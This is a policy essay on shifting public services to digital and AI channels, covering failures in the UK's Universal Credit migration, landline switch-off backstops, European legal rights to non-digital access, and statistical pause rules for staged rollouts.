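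The remaining 3% came to about 17,000 people, according to Benefits and Work's *17,000 ESA claimants fail UC migration, so far*. Anyone who had not claimed by week 12 should have entered the process, so roughly one in 13 of those who entered it still lost their benefit.

CPAG found that the department's help came only a week before the deadline, that callers did not check a person's records before ringing, and that the help stopped when the person submitted a claim. One claimant could not read or write, used a wheelchair and had cancer. When someone at her doctor's surgery read her the letter, she thought it was calling her a migrant. She bought a tent and some potatoes in case she and her daughter lost their home. The department's caller gave her four more weeks but no other help. After CPAG stepped in, an official helped her claim, but she then had to manage an online journal she could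 not read, and she was skipping meals while she waited for the first payment.

A separate advice service, Help to Claim, supported people up to their first correct payment, and a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament in November 2024 promised it up to £15 million more for ESA claimants. But the service depended on people asking for help.

*Urgent Concerns Regarding Universal Credit Managed Migration* (2026), which the National Association of Welfare Rights Advisers sent to MPs in March 2026, includes the case of a man with schizophrenia whose ESA and Housing Benefit stopped in May 2025 after he missed the deadline to claim Universal Credit. His sister helped him claim by phone and explained his illness, but the department closed the claim because he did not attend an identity interview. His rent went unpaid, and his family noticed that he was not buying food.

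In another case, a visiting officer started a housebound person's claim but needed bank details. The care agency sent them within days, but nobody submitted the claim, and the old benefits stopped.

Advisers see the cases that go wrong, so their cases cannot show how common such failures were. They do show that a person can respond, with help, and still end up with nothing. When an MP asked how many people the move from ESA had put into rent arrears, the minister replied that the department did not hold the data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026).

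The department also treated some people who claimed late as if it had never assessed their health. This left them without the extra payment for people too ill to prepare for work and exposed them to penalties for not preparing. The department first told advisers that the old health decision could not carry over after a missed deadline. NAWRA's *ESA claimants who fail to migrate to universal credit by final deadline* (2026) reports that the department later accepted that the extra payment should apply from the start of the new claim.

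### The 2026 extension and how it ended

The department had planned to close all the old benefits by the end of March 2026. It closed Income Support and income-based Jobseeker's Allowance on time, but gave the remaining ESA and Housing Benefit claimants until "the end of the summer" (Markson, 2026, *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*).

UK Parliament's *Abolition of Legacy Benefits* (2026), a ministerial statement of 20 April, set the date at 30 June and exempted people who needed time to find an appointee, someone with authority to handle a claim for a person who cannot. According to Osborne's *Income-related ESA*, the exemption covered anyone who had an appointee just before 1 July, or whom the department had judged in the previous six months to be likely to need one. A new appointee would get at least three months to claim. For everyone else, any remaining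 awards of income-related ESA ended on 1 July, apart from short run-on payments. The minister promised to set a final date for the exempt group "when it is safe to do so".

The programme ended with a small group on continuation. This was a sound choice for people who could not act for themselves, but it came late. At the end of March only 1,131 people were still in progress, and more than 300 times as many had lost their old benefit.

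The exemption also depended on whether a person could legally act rather than whether they could cope. NAWRA describes a housebound claimant whose case coach refused more time because the person had the mental capacity to claim and had not done so. Councils reported requests to become appointees for people who had managed ESA on their own for years and needed only some help with the new form.

### When a department could move people itself

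In its March letter, NAWRA asked MPs to consider recommending that the department transfer the remaining ESA claimants automatically. Whether an agency can do that depends on what information the new benefit requires and who already holds it.

| Fact needed for Universal Credit | Households with tax credits only | People with ESA and Housing Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Current earnings | Payroll records for employees, nothing as current for the self-employed | Payroll records, and most have little or no work |
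| Savings | Not part of the tax credit test | Already part of the test |
| Rent | Often missing | Held by the council |
| Health | Mostly not assessed | Already assessed by DWP |

Copying old tax credit awards across to Universal Credit would have been a mistake. It would have left out the housing help that a third of movers turned out to qualify for, and carried forward income figures that were often a year old. According to Timmins, such figures led to about £2.2 billion in overpayments in the first year of tax credits, and many families had to repay money they had already spent. The National Audit Office estimated that 80% of tax credit claimants moved to Universal Credit with overpayment debts.

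The case for automatic transfer was much stronger for ESA. In CPAG's figures, 84% of ESA claimants were in a group that the department did not expect to work or prepare for work. The department had their health decisions and payment details, and councils had records of their rents. Some facts would still have needed checking, but an official could have done that after starting the new award.

A rough test helps where the department cannot tell who still qualifies. Paying people who have not replied for another month is worthwhile if

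q × L > (1 − q) × P

where q is the share of them who are still entitled, L is what an entitled person loses if the payment stops, and P is the month's payment. If L equals P, the department should go on paying when more than half still qualify. A missed month can also bring rent arrears and illness, and if that makes L three times P, the threshold falls to a quarter. People on long-term sickness benefits would almost certainly pass. Households with a small Working Tax Credit and rising wages might not, so one default for all 2.35 million people was probably wrong for some of them.

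Existing data helps claimants only if the new system uses it. When ESA claimants first moved in large numbers in 2024, Universal Credit took a month to apply the department's decision that they were too ill to work. Until then, it automatically gave them work requirements, such as writing a CV. CPAG heard from a claimant with severe mental health needs and a history of self-harm who had been given these requirements. The department introduced an automated fix in late November, two months after CPAG became aware of the problem. By then, 80,000 ESA claimants had received notices.

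### If AI made the transfer

An AI system could do some of the work that made automatic transfer hard. It could search old letters, tenancy agreements and call notes for a missing rent figure, or detect that a claim had gone unsubmitted for a week because nobody had matched the bank details. It could also give staff a short summary of a person's illness and past contacts before they called, which would have addressed one of CPAG's complaints at little risk.

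Letting it complete the transfer is riskier. A blank box on a form stops the transfer, but an AI system may fill the box with a plausible rent from an expired tenancy. It may also misapply a rule to everyone in the same situation, as happened with the work requirements, and in one night instead of three months. In the earlier formula for average loss, c was the chance that the user or an official would catch an error in time. The people being moved are those who did not answer, and someone who does not open letters will rarely catch an error, so nearly all of c has to come from officials.

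A department could reduce the risk by having the AI system collect the facts and record their sources, while ordinary software with published rules calculates the award. The department could also pay at least the old amount until the person or an official has confirmed the new one, and keep the old record so that staff can reverse a bad transfer. Officials should check a random sample as well as the cases the system flags, because it won't flag errors it fails to detect.

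The AI system should not infer from silence that someone no longer needs a benefit. A model trained on the tax credit results would learn that people with small awards often do not reply, and might classify them as able to manage without the money. But those records do not distinguish a family that no longer qualified from one that could not get past the website.

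## The backstop for people the new service cannot serve

When the UK closed its old benefits in 2026, it left a small group of claimants on them because they could not legally act for themselves. Most changeovers end with a group like this, and the department has to serve it somehow. A backstop does that only if it meets four conditions:

- Its staff can finish the whole task. A helpline that can only explain the website is no use to someone who cannot use the website.
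- People can reach it directly, through a published number or address. If callers first have to convince an AI system that it has failed them, the ones it understands worst will find it hardest to get out.
- It has its own staff and budget, so that managers can't lend its people to a busier queue.
- The people who need it know about it, because the department told them through a channel they already use.

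Officials at the backstop can still use AI, for instance to find an old letter or draft a reply, as long as they have the authority to settle the case.

People who missed the closing date but could use the new service need a temporary backstop, which can be basic and should have an end date. Someone with advanced dementia and no relative to act for them needs a permanent one, as good as the service everyone else gets. A department that mistakes a permanent need for a temporary one will cut the person off when the backstop ends, whereas the opposite mistake only costs money. Ireland's target, in the Department of the Taoiseach's *Apply* (2026), is to put all key public services online by 2030, with 90% of use online, which would still leave a tenth of use offline.

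### Emergency Voice Access

The UK's landline programme has a temporary backstop called Emergency Voice Access (EVAc), a basic phone service for homes still on the old network after 31 January 2027. Customers don't have to apply, because Openreach moves the line, and they keep their handset and number. Households that do nothing therefore still have a phone service, which is a much safer default than disconnecting them, as Virgin Media did to telecare customers who had not replied.

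ISPreview's *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off* (2026) describes the plan for a pilot in the Salisbury and Mildenhall areas from August, covering single lines that had not moved in time because the customer had not responded or the provider had been slow. Openreach excluded lines that providers had flagged as serving vulnerable customers or critical infrastructure, which have separate processes. Protection for these customers therefore again depends on the provider's records. The article adds that EVAc will not carry signals from critical alarms or lift phones, so a telecare user whose provider never recorded the alarm could keep a dial tone but lose the alarm.

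Openreach first planned to remove broadband from each line before moving it, so a household that ignored the letters would have lost its internet but kept its phone. In September, Jackson reported that Openreach would now keep broadband running "where technically possible".

Providers can sell EVAc under their own names. Jackson (2026), in *EE UK to launch new Limited Landline Services*, reports that customers of EE, a BT brand, will lose voicemail and some calling features and will pay more. EE plans to start contacting them in mid-December. It will probably move phone-only customers from 1 February and those with broadband on the same line from mid-April. EE has to separate the services of people with several lines on one account before it can move them. A tiny number of customers in areas with the oldest broadband may get a free mobile handset instead, or have to look for another provider.

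According to ISPreview's *Openreach Says No BIG BANG in Jan 2027* (2026), Juliette Scott of Openreach warned that it is harder to get people off EVAc, so the company will try to avoid using it. One reason may be that leaving can require cancelling the service and ordering a new one, as it does at EE. Customers also have a working phone and, so far, no published date on which it will stop. The main remaining pressure to leave is price. Openreach will charge providers £35 a month before tax (£420 a year) for the basic version, and providers can pass this on to customers, as they could with the earlier doubling of wholesale prices.

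Business data lines have no backstop, because EVAc replaces a single analogue line and does not work with ISDN or with multiline services, which group several lines together. About 44,000 of these remained in late November, some of them in hospitals, councils, prisons and schools (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach warn UK emergency services and public sector at risk*). An organisation with an IT department can reasonably be expected to plan ahead, as the Fire and Rescue Service did when it began six years ago by identifying more than 5,000 lines, but the patients and prisoners who depend on a forgotten line never received a notice. A hospital worker commenting on ISPreview's April article described finding another emergency line in the emergency department, from a different provider, after staff had already converted several others.

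### Rights to a route that isn't digital

Openreach built EVAc without a general legal duty to offer a backstop. Some countries require one by law, but they differ on who can use it.

In *N° 452798* (2022), France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled on a decree that made foreigners apply online for certain residence permits, starting with students. The court held that the state can make an online procedure compulsory, but only if people keep normal access to the service and can exercise their rights in practice. The government must consider how complex the procedure is, what is at stake, how the online tool works and how well the people concerned can use it.

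For residence permits, where an application can affect a person's right to stay and work, the court required that people who lack the equipment, or who struggle with the tool or the procedure, get help, in person if remote help is not enough. It also required an alternative for people who still can't apply because of how the tool is designed or works. The decree provided none, so the court annulled it to that extent and told officials to accept these applications by other means until the government changed the rules.

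The right to another route is narrow. Applicants must first have done everything required of them, including using the help on offer, and the online tool itself must be what prevents them from applying. Preferring to apply in person is not enough. The court also found that the online procedure became compulsory on 1 May 2021, but the minister did not arrange for the decree's promised help in full until 1 November.

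Winning in court did not quickly produce a working backstop. The Ligue des droits de l'homme (LDH), one of the groups that brought the case, complained in *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023) that the government took ten months to issue a new decree, that the decree still had no effect because the detailed rules were missing, and that local state offices were not following the ruling. La Cimade (2024), another claimant, described applicants who could not submit the form because they lacked one required document, and others who received no receipt. It argues that the case law requires authorities always to offer an alternative, a claim that goes further than the 2022 ruling.

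In Belgium, the Brussels region passed a law in 2024 that puts public services online but requires authorities to keep a physical reception, a phone service and contact by post. Fourteen associations and two trade unions challenged its exceptions. The Constitutional Court dismissed the challenge in *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025) but interpreted the exceptions strictly. An authority can replace one of the three routes only with a non-digital alternative that gives at least equivalent service, such as home visits or a shared counter. It cannot use cost as a reason to drop all three.

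This guarantee covers every user, for any reason, although authorities can disregard it for business matters. The drafting history also states that people with a right to communicate online have no duty to do so. The regional law therefore protects people who prefer to deal with an official. The Constitution requires only that people who struggle with digital tools keep effective access, without specifying its form. It also forbids legislators to reduce social protection significantly without reasonable justification, so a later government could not easily remove the guarantee.

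The law does not explicitly require a person, rather than AI, to answer the phone. An early draft promised contact with "an official of the public authority", but the final text requires only "a telephone service". The Court describes the three routes as non-digital, which suggests that a phone line answered by software would not be enough, but nobody had asked it to decide that.

A 2023 Flemish decree, described in Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 26/2025* (2025), requires public authorities and lawyers who represent clients to use a digital platform in certain administrative courts. According to the Flemish government, people who represent themselves can choose paper, but if they start on the platform they must stay on it. A benefits agency could similarly require landlords and employers to use its new service while leaving claimants free to choose.

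In Denmark, residents aged 15 or over must receive official mail in a digital mailbox unless they have an exemption. Section 5 of the Digital Post Act, in the official law database Retsinformation, allows exemptions for people who cannot receive their mail digitally because of special circumstances. The Danish Institute for Human Rights lists disability and having no device at home among the grounds.

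Denmark's exemption rules were strict at first. A minister said in an answer published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, that a lack of computer skills would not count as grounds for exemption, because officials could help those people learn. By 2021 the government was proposing a catch-all ground that would let officials accept a person's own statement that they could not manage, according to the charity Ældre Sagen (2021). Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the government's digital agency, now instructs staff in its guidance not to test the request. A person normally goes to the municipality, shows identification and signs a declaration.

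The exemption lasts until the person chooses to register again. Parliament made older, temporary exemptions indefinite, and the citizens' portal borger.dk told people they did not need to do anything to keep them. Under Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om fravigelse fra obligatorisk digital selvbetjening* (2023), exempt people can now also ask to use whatever alternative to an online form the relevant law provides. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, this applies everywhere except in the courts' portals and in business matters. Denmark does not officially offer the exemption to people who just prefer paper, but anyone willing to sign the declaration can get it.

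Australia's Digital Inclusion Standard has applied to new federal services since January 2025 and to existing public-facing ones since January 2026, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Transition approach*. Among other things, agencies are expected to give people flexibility and choice in how they use a service, but the standard gives no individual a legal right to a counter or a phone line.

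### Rights to human review

A right to human review applies only after a decision has been made, so it does not help people who could not complete the application.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way, such as the refusal of a benefit. But national law can authorise these decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and the regulation does not specify which safeguards such a law must include. Whether a claimant can insist on an official's involvement therefore depends partly on the country.

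Having an official sign each decision may not exempt an agency from the article. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when an official routinely follows a system's recommendation.

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems, including those that assess claims for public benefits, to be designed so that people can oversee them. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those that assess benefit claims.

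No general federal law in the United States gives people the right to have a human review an automated decision. The Constitution gives some protection to people who already receive benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, but in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed disability insurance payments to stop before a hearing. These rights apply whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

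US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum on AI from the Office of Management and Budget. If an AI system seriously affects people's rights or access to services, the agency must give them timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Under the 2024 memorandum it replaced, agencies also had to let people opt out of the AI system and deal with a person, where practicable. The 2025 memorandum dropped that requirement.

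| Place | What people can get | Who can get it | Is a preference enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Help with the online residence-permit application, and another route if the tool blocks it | Foreigners who must apply online | No |
| Brussels region | A counter, phone service and post, or a non-digital equivalent | Every user, except for business matters | Yes |
| Denmark | Letters on paper, and an alternative to many compulsory online forms | People who declare that they can't use digital post | Officially no, but staff don't test the declaration |
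| Australia | Services that meet an inclusion standard | No individual right | No |
| European Union | Limits on fully automated decisions, with safeguards | Anyone facing such a decision | For some decisions, but not for making a claim |
| United States | A hearing on lost benefits, and human review of some federal AI decisions | People affected by the decision | For review, but not for making a claim |

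### How a backstop fails

Without extra funding, a small municipality can have a firm legal duty to keep its counters accessible and no staff free to carry it out. The literacy charity Lire et Ecrire, the lead claimant in the Brussels case, reported that the responsible minister did not answer when asked how much the region would spend to help municipalities widen access to their counters. The Belgian Council of State, which advises on draft laws, had wanted the law to set minimum standards for cost, quality, opening hours and distance, but the final text requires only "adequate" access and suitable opening hours.

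Eligibility tests can also block the people a backstop is for. France's alternative route is open only to applicants who have already tried the online one, so they need some way to prove that it failed. An agency can create the same problem by asking for a reference number that only the AI system issues, or by sending a security code to a mobile phone the person doesn't have. Denmark avoids this by accepting a signed declaration at the municipality, although getting there is hard for someone who is housebound. Accepting the declaration by phone, by post or from a care worker would solve most of that problem.

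Waits at the backstop tend to be longer because it has few staff. In the earlier model of a queue with one official, the average wait equals the average length of a call when the official is busy half the time. If calls average 20 minutes, keeping the average wait to 20 minutes means leaving the official free for half the day, which efficiency reviewers will see as waste. Ten officials sharing a queue can be busy 90% of the time with an average wait of about 13 minutes.

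Several departments could get this advantage by running a backstop together, and the Brussels government gave partnerships between authorities as an example of a lawful alternative. An official who knows housing support may know little about disability claims, so a shared team would need to be able to bring specialists from each department into a call. The drafting history of the Brussels law also suggests a useful standard for waits, because it compares quality and waiting times with what the authority offered before it went online. A backstop will always seem slow compared with the AI service, but without any standard a department may not notice it getting slower.

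Staff can also lose their knowledge of the work. Once the AI system handles the ordinary claims, officials at the backstop see only unusual ones, and new recruits have no easy cases to learn on. The department could have these officials also check a sample of the AI system's decisions, so that they keep seeing ordinary claims. Working at the backstop would also help them check the system, because they would hear from people it had failed.

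A backstop often depends on a service that someone else runs. Denmark's exempt residents rely on the post, but the national carrier, PostNord, stopped delivering letters at the end of 2025. A private company, DAO, took over and collects letters from mailboxes inside shops, or from the doorstep for a small extra fee, according to the BBC's *Denmark ending letter deliveries is a sign of the digital times*.

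The official information about the change was on a website. Ældre Sagen's *Hjælp til de mennesker, som er fritaget for digital post* (2025), a letter to the transport minister two weeks before the change, pointed out that many of the roughly 249,000 exempt people could not read it. The responsible agency had told the charity that it planned no further information. The delivery companies could not write to exempt people because only the government had access to the list. A single letter from the government to each of them would have been enough.

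### Whether a good backstop stops people moving

A finance ministry may object that a good backstop gives people no reason to use the new service. The Latin American survey described earlier found that people tend to stay with what they know. The same worry is one reason Openreach made EVAc limited and expensive.

Denmark offers the best evidence on what people do when they can leave a compulsory digital service fairly easily. In the first quarter of 2026, 4,860,331 people there were registered for digital post and 238,479 were exempt, or 4.7% of the combined total, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*. The agency's *Numbers and Statistics* reports that 75% of people aged 15 to 89 prefer to deal with public tasks digitally. About a quarter don't express that preference, more than five times the share who are exempt, so most people who would rather not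 use a digital service evidently use it anyway.

Some of them may be put off by the visit to the municipality or unwilling to sign a declaration they think is untrue. Others may have a relative who reads their mail. Internet use is also unusually high in Denmark, where 86% of people aged 75 to 89 had been online in the previous three months, a higher share than at similar ages in the UK survey described earlier. A country like the UK should expect more than 5% of people to need an exemption, and we can't tell from Denmark how many would take one that required no declaration.

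Still, the Danish design seems better than making the backstop unpleasant. Denmark asks for a little effort once, at the start, and then provides the service indefinitely, while higher prices and long queues burden people every time they use it. People who can't use the new service only lose when the backstop gets worse.

Letting people choose the phone also costs less than ministries may fear. In the worked example from the start, a phone contact costs £4.50 more than an automated one. If a tenth of the 1.8 million contacts that had moved returned to the phone, the government would pay about £810,000 more a year, compared with the £4.1 million it was saving by moving them. The choice becomes expensive only if so many people prefer the phone that the government needs a much larger phone operation.

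The objection is much stronger for temporary backstops, because most people on them can move to the new service and the old system may be expensive to keep. An end date is a fair way to get them to move, provided someone contacts each person beforehand and transfers those who can't manage the new service to the permanent backstop.

### Who should pay

Someone has to pay the rising cost per contact, which reached £55 a call in the worked example. Openreach's answer is to charge for the backstop, and EE's customers will pay part of the bill. Charging can work when it reaches a company that can act. It would be a poor model for benefits, where people often remain on the phone line because of disability or poverty. Belgium's national council for disabled people has asked for non-digital options at no extra charge.

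It is fairer to spread the cost over everyone who uses the service, since automation saves money only because most people moved to the new service. With 200,000 contacts still made by phone, the government in the example pays £15.9 million for 2 million contacts. That averages £7.95 each, down from £10 before the change, even though the phone line's fixed cost has not fallen.

The department could reduce that cost further by replacing the line with a smaller, shared backstop. Suppose its share of the fixed cost is £2 million a year, and each of the 200,000 contacts costs £10 because the calls are longer. The total is £4 million. Compared with the £11 million old line, the department saves £7 million, almost two thirds of what it would save by leaving those callers with nothing. (These figures are for illustration, like the earlier ones.)

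Who pays for the backstop also matters. If the department pays for everything, it gains by letting the backstop deteriorate. If the finance ministry pays for everything, the department gains by sending its difficult cases there instead of fixing the AI system. Splitting the bill would weaken both incentives. The finance ministry could pay the fixed cost, so that closing the backstop saves the department nothing, and the department could pay for each case that goes there. The department would then save money whenever it improved the new service enough for someone to manage without help. It could still save money by hiding the phone number, so the ministry should make its share of the funding depend on independent checks that callers can find the number and get through.

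## Testing each step before taking the next

A department can switch off an AI system in a day, but it cannot quickly replace officials it has let go or get back a building it has given up. It therefore needs to check whether each step has stranded anyone before taking the next. This requires measures that get worse when people lose a service, and a rule, written in advance, for pausing when those measures worsen.

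### Measures that notice a stranded person

Departments often judge a new service by channel shift, meaning how many contacts have moved to it. This figure can improve when someone gives up. For example, a claimant who tries an AI service, gets stuck, and loses a benefit she was entitled to may still count towards the shift.

| Measure | Effect of this one claimant |
|---|---|
| Accounts registered | Rises, if she registered before getting stuck |
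| Calls handled without an official | Rises, if the system counts a hang-up as handled |
| Calls avoided | Rises, because she stops phoning |
| Satisfaction among people who finished | No change |
| Tasks completed, by group, compared with the older channel | Falls |
| Correct outcomes | Falls, if officials also check people who gave up |
| Total time from first contact to result | Rises, if the clock keeps running on unfinished cases |
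| Abandoned attempts | Rises |
| Entitled people without the benefit | Rises |
| Past users who appear in no record | Rises, until someone traces her |

The average time to payment leaves out people who give up. If 100 entitled people claim, 90 get the right payment in 10 days and 10 give up, the average is 10 days, the same as if all 100 had been paid correctly in that time. The share with the right payment within 30 days of first contact is 90%. This measure captures giving up, errors and delay. Callbacks and repeat calls count towards the 30 days. From here on, a *loss* means an entitled person who doesn't have the right result by day 30.

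To find losses, officials have to work through a sample of cases again without seeing the AI system's answers. They have to draw the sample from everyone who made contact, because completed claims leave out people who never finished one.

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* measures service mostly by how many people move to online and automated channels and how fast the agency responds. The agency had 97.3 million online accounts in fiscal 2025 and wants 110 million by fiscal 2027. It also wants to cut the average speed of answer, which counts many callbacks as no wait, from 15 minutes to 3. It reports that callers dealt with nearly 90% of calls through self-service or a callback, a figure that groups people the chatbot helped with people who waited two hours for a return call. Some targets matter directly to claimants, such as cutting the time for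 an initial disability decision from 226 days to 140. But no target covers the share of callers whose problem the agency solved, either overall or for any group. The three payment accuracy targets cover overpayments but not underpayments.

Few governments measure how often their digital services fail. Of the 36 countries covered in the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), 26 measured satisfaction with digital services in 2025 and 14 measured how long a transaction took. Only 8 measured unfinished transactions, and 8 measured "failure demand", meaning enquiries that arise because a service went wrong. Five countries (Australia, Israel, Portugal, Türkiye and the UK) measured both unfinished transactions and failure demand. The OECD also found that only half of countries use such data when deciding how to improve services.

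### What the UK's television goals could detect

The UK's television switchover had clearer goals than most programmes. Pumfrey lists four "critical success factors". One was to convert the transmitters on time, and the other three concerned viewers.

| Goal | How to test it | Losses it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of people aware of the switchover five months before it started | A survey | People who knew about it but did not know what to do, or could not do it |
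| Everyone who asked the Help Scheme for help got it in time | The scheme's records | People who needed help and never asked |
| Everyone who chose to convert their main set could do so by the final switch-off | Hard to test, because no record shows who chose | People who could not afford to convert, did nothing, or had trouble afterwards |

Awareness was the easiest goal to measure but the poorest indicator of whether people were ready. In early 2008, according to the National Audit Office, 89% of people had heard of the switchover but only two thirds said they understood what to do. The progress reports also did not profile the 3.7 million households without digital television, so the government departments in charge did not know why those households had not converted.

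The households that "chose" not to convert, in the last goal, could have included some that could not afford to. The Public Accounts Committee heard that around 10% of homes might need a better aerial, which could take the cost to £200. The goal also ignored second sets, although 11.8 million households still owned 26 million unconverted televisions between them. By 2010, according to the Communications Consumer Panel, the main problems for viewers were retuning and overlapping signals from neighbouring regions. These could affect people whose sets had already been counted as a success.

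Pumfrey describes a monthly national survey of 1,300 people, interviewed at home, with quotas for older and disabled people. An evenly spread sample of that size would include only two or three people from the 52,000 homes served by the Selkirk transmitter. The programme also ran focus groups in each region before and after the switch, which could reveal a problem but not how many people had it.

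Tougher goals were possible. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2002), the government said it would not complete the switch until 95% of consumers had access to digital equipment. New Zealand's Going Digital programme aimed for 98% of households still on analogue to convert in every region, alongside 99% awareness, according to its *Post implementation review*. A household that did nothing counted against the conversion target, and a good result in one region could not make up for a bad one in another. But a region could still meet the target while leaving one group behind, since the remaining 2% of households might all be people with the same difficulty.

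### A pause rule in numbers

A pause rule needs a number that triggers it, and chance makes that number harder to choose than it looks. Suppose officials on the phone line already fail 3% of callers by day 30, and the department expects the AI system to do no worse. It tries the system with 400 people, so it expects to lose 12. Even if the true rate is exactly 3%, the result will vary from one group of 400 to the next, by a typical amount called the standard error:

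√(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) = 0.0085, or about 0.85 percentage points

If 20 people are lost, the rate is 5%, which is 2 percentage points, or 2.3 standard errors, above plan. Chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in 50, so the department should pause.

But a rule that pauses the rollout only at 20 losses would miss many bad services. If the true loss rate is 5%, a group of 400 will lose fewer than 20 people nearly half the time.

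| Pause if at least this many of 400 are lost | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 3% | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 53% |
| 17 | 10% | 79% |
| 14 | 32% | 94% |

The department should tolerate more false alarms than a scientist would, because a needless pause wastes money but a missed one means losing claimants. A reasonable compromise is to pause if 20 people are lost and to test another 400 if the number is between 17 and 19. Larger groups make the choice easier, since a 5% loss among 4,000 people would be more than seven standard errors above plan. But by then 200 people would have been lost, so the department should start small and expand.

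A department has to base its expected drop-out rate on measurement. The UK assumed that 3% of households would not move to Universal Credit, but 21% of the early cases ended without a claim. The department should also decide what rate is acceptable before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it gets.

The department also has to wait for losses to appear. With a 30-day measure, it cannot judge a group until at least 30 days after the last person joined. Some harms, such as debt from an overpayment, take longer to appear, so it should check the same people again after six months.

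### Why the average can pass while a group fails

Imagine 10,000 callers, of whom 9,000 find the AI system easy and 1,000 find it hard. The system loses 1% of the first 9,000, which is 90 people, and 20% of the other 1,000, which is 200 people. The average loss is

(90 + 200) / 10,000 = 2.9%

That is slightly better than the phone line's 3%, so a pause rule based on the average would let the department carry on while one in five people in the smaller group lost out.

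A random 400 of these callers would include about 40 from the smaller group, and about eight of them would be lost, which anyone who looked at that group separately would notice. But if the group's loss rate were 8%, about three of the 40 would be lost, and at least three would be lost about one time in eight even if the true rate were 3%. So the department should invite 400 people from each group it worries about, as well as 400 at random.

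Testing several groups brings more false alarms. With five samples of 400 and no real problem in any of them, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one would reach 20 losses, and about a one in three chance that at least one would fall between 17 and 19. The extra false alarms are worth accepting, since following up another 400 people costs £20,000 at the £50 a person used earlier for tracing.

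Each group also needs its own baseline. If the phone line already fails 8% of callers who need an interpreter, an AI system that also fails 8% of them has not made things worse. But the department has learned that these callers were getting poor service all along, and it would be wrong to make 8% the standard.

### A worked schedule for a benefits phone line

The figures in this schedule are illustrative and continue the earlier example of a line that takes 2 million calls a year from 500,000 people, an average of four each. Each official has 1,400 hours a year for calls and is busy for 85% of that time, so can handle about 71,400 minutes of calls a year.

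| Type of call | Calls a year | Minutes each | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about opening hours and rules | 700,000 | 5 | 49 |
| Changes of address and other details | 500,000 | 7 | 49 |
| New claims and their evidence | 600,000 | 15 | 126 |
| Reassessments, urgent problems, and callers who cannot use the AI system | 200,000 | 20 | 56 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 10 on average | 280 |

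The department plans to move the first three types, one at a time, and to leave the fourth with officials.

| Stage | Months | Minimum number of officials |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1–12 | 280 |
| Questions move | 13–18 | 280 |
| Changes of details move | 19–27 | 231 |
| New claims move | 28–39 | 182 |
| Notice period | 40–51 | 127 |
| After the closing date | From 52 | 56 |

In the baseline year, officials take every call. The department records who phoned, why, and which group they belong to, and follows a sample of callers to find the loss rate. To keep the example simple, the rate is 3% in every group.

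Each step starts with 2,000 people: 400 chosen at random and 400 from each of four groups (people who need an interpreter, people who are deaf or hard of hearing, people with no internet, and people who rely on someone else to call). On day 30 an official checks each case and fixes anything that has gone wrong, treating the date of first contact as the date of the claim. If the test passes, the system opens in a randomly chosen third of areas, and then everywhere.

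The department must always have enough officials to take back all the work moved in the latest step. It can release the 49 officials who answered questions only when that step has passed its tests everywhere and the measured time officials spend on the work has fallen for three months.

About 50,000 people still depend on officials at month 40. Giving each of them two hours of help would take 100,000 hours, or 71 officials for a year. The department can use some of the officials freed by the new-claims move, since they already know the benefit. It therefore needs to keep at least 127 officials during the notice period, with 56 on the phones and 71 helping people.

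Those 50,000 people get a letter in month 40 and a call from a helper by month 42. Anyone who still hasn't been reached gets a visit from month 43 onward. People who do nothing keep the benefit and go onto the backstop list. The old phone number keeps working. The AI system answers it, and callers can press zero at any point to reach an official.

The department pauses the next expansion if any sample of 400 has 20 or more losses. If a sample has 17 to 19, the department tests another 400 from that group.

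**Conditions for closing.** The department decides at the end of month 45, six months before the closing date and before it gives staff notice. It goes ahead only if:

- every group passed its latest test on the current model;
- nobody who asked for help is still waiting;
- the backstop has been open, with its own staff and published number, for at least three months;
- no more than 1% of past callers are stranded, even if every person it could not trace counts as stranded.

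If any condition fails, it can postpone once, for up to six months. That would cost about £5.5 million, which is in the budget from the start.

**Backstop.** The line's building closes and 56 officials stay on a line shared with other services, at a cost of £4 million a year.

When the supplier changes the model, the department reruns its stored questions about opening hours and rules, which takes minutes. For claims, it repeats the test with 2,000 new people before switching to the new model. Each claims retest costs £100,000, so two a year would use up about 3% of the £7 million that closing the line saves. Recruitment and the 30-day check take about three months, so the contract has to require the supplier to keep the old model available for longer than that.

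### A step that fails

Suppose the test of new claims, which starts in month 28, gives these results.

| Sample of 400 | Lost | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 11 | 2.8% |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | 12 | 3.0% |
| No internet | 13 | 3.3% |
| Rely on someone else to call | 10 | 2.5% |
| Need an interpreter | 31 | 7.8% |

The random sample did slightly better than the phone line, so a department that looked only at the overall figure would have expanded. But the interpreter group's result was more than five standard errors above plan, so the rule applies.

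That day, the department sends claimants who need an interpreter back to officials and cancels the opening in the first third of areas. Officials call all 77 people who were lost, pay them what they are owed, and then look for the cause.

In 22 of the 31 cases, the system had recorded the claimant's weekly rent as monthly. A claimant whose rent was £150 a week, or £650 a month, would be £500 a month short if the benefit covered the full rent. Every box on the form was filled in, and the official who approved it saw nothing wrong. In the other nine cases, the claimant gave up after the system asked for the same document twice.

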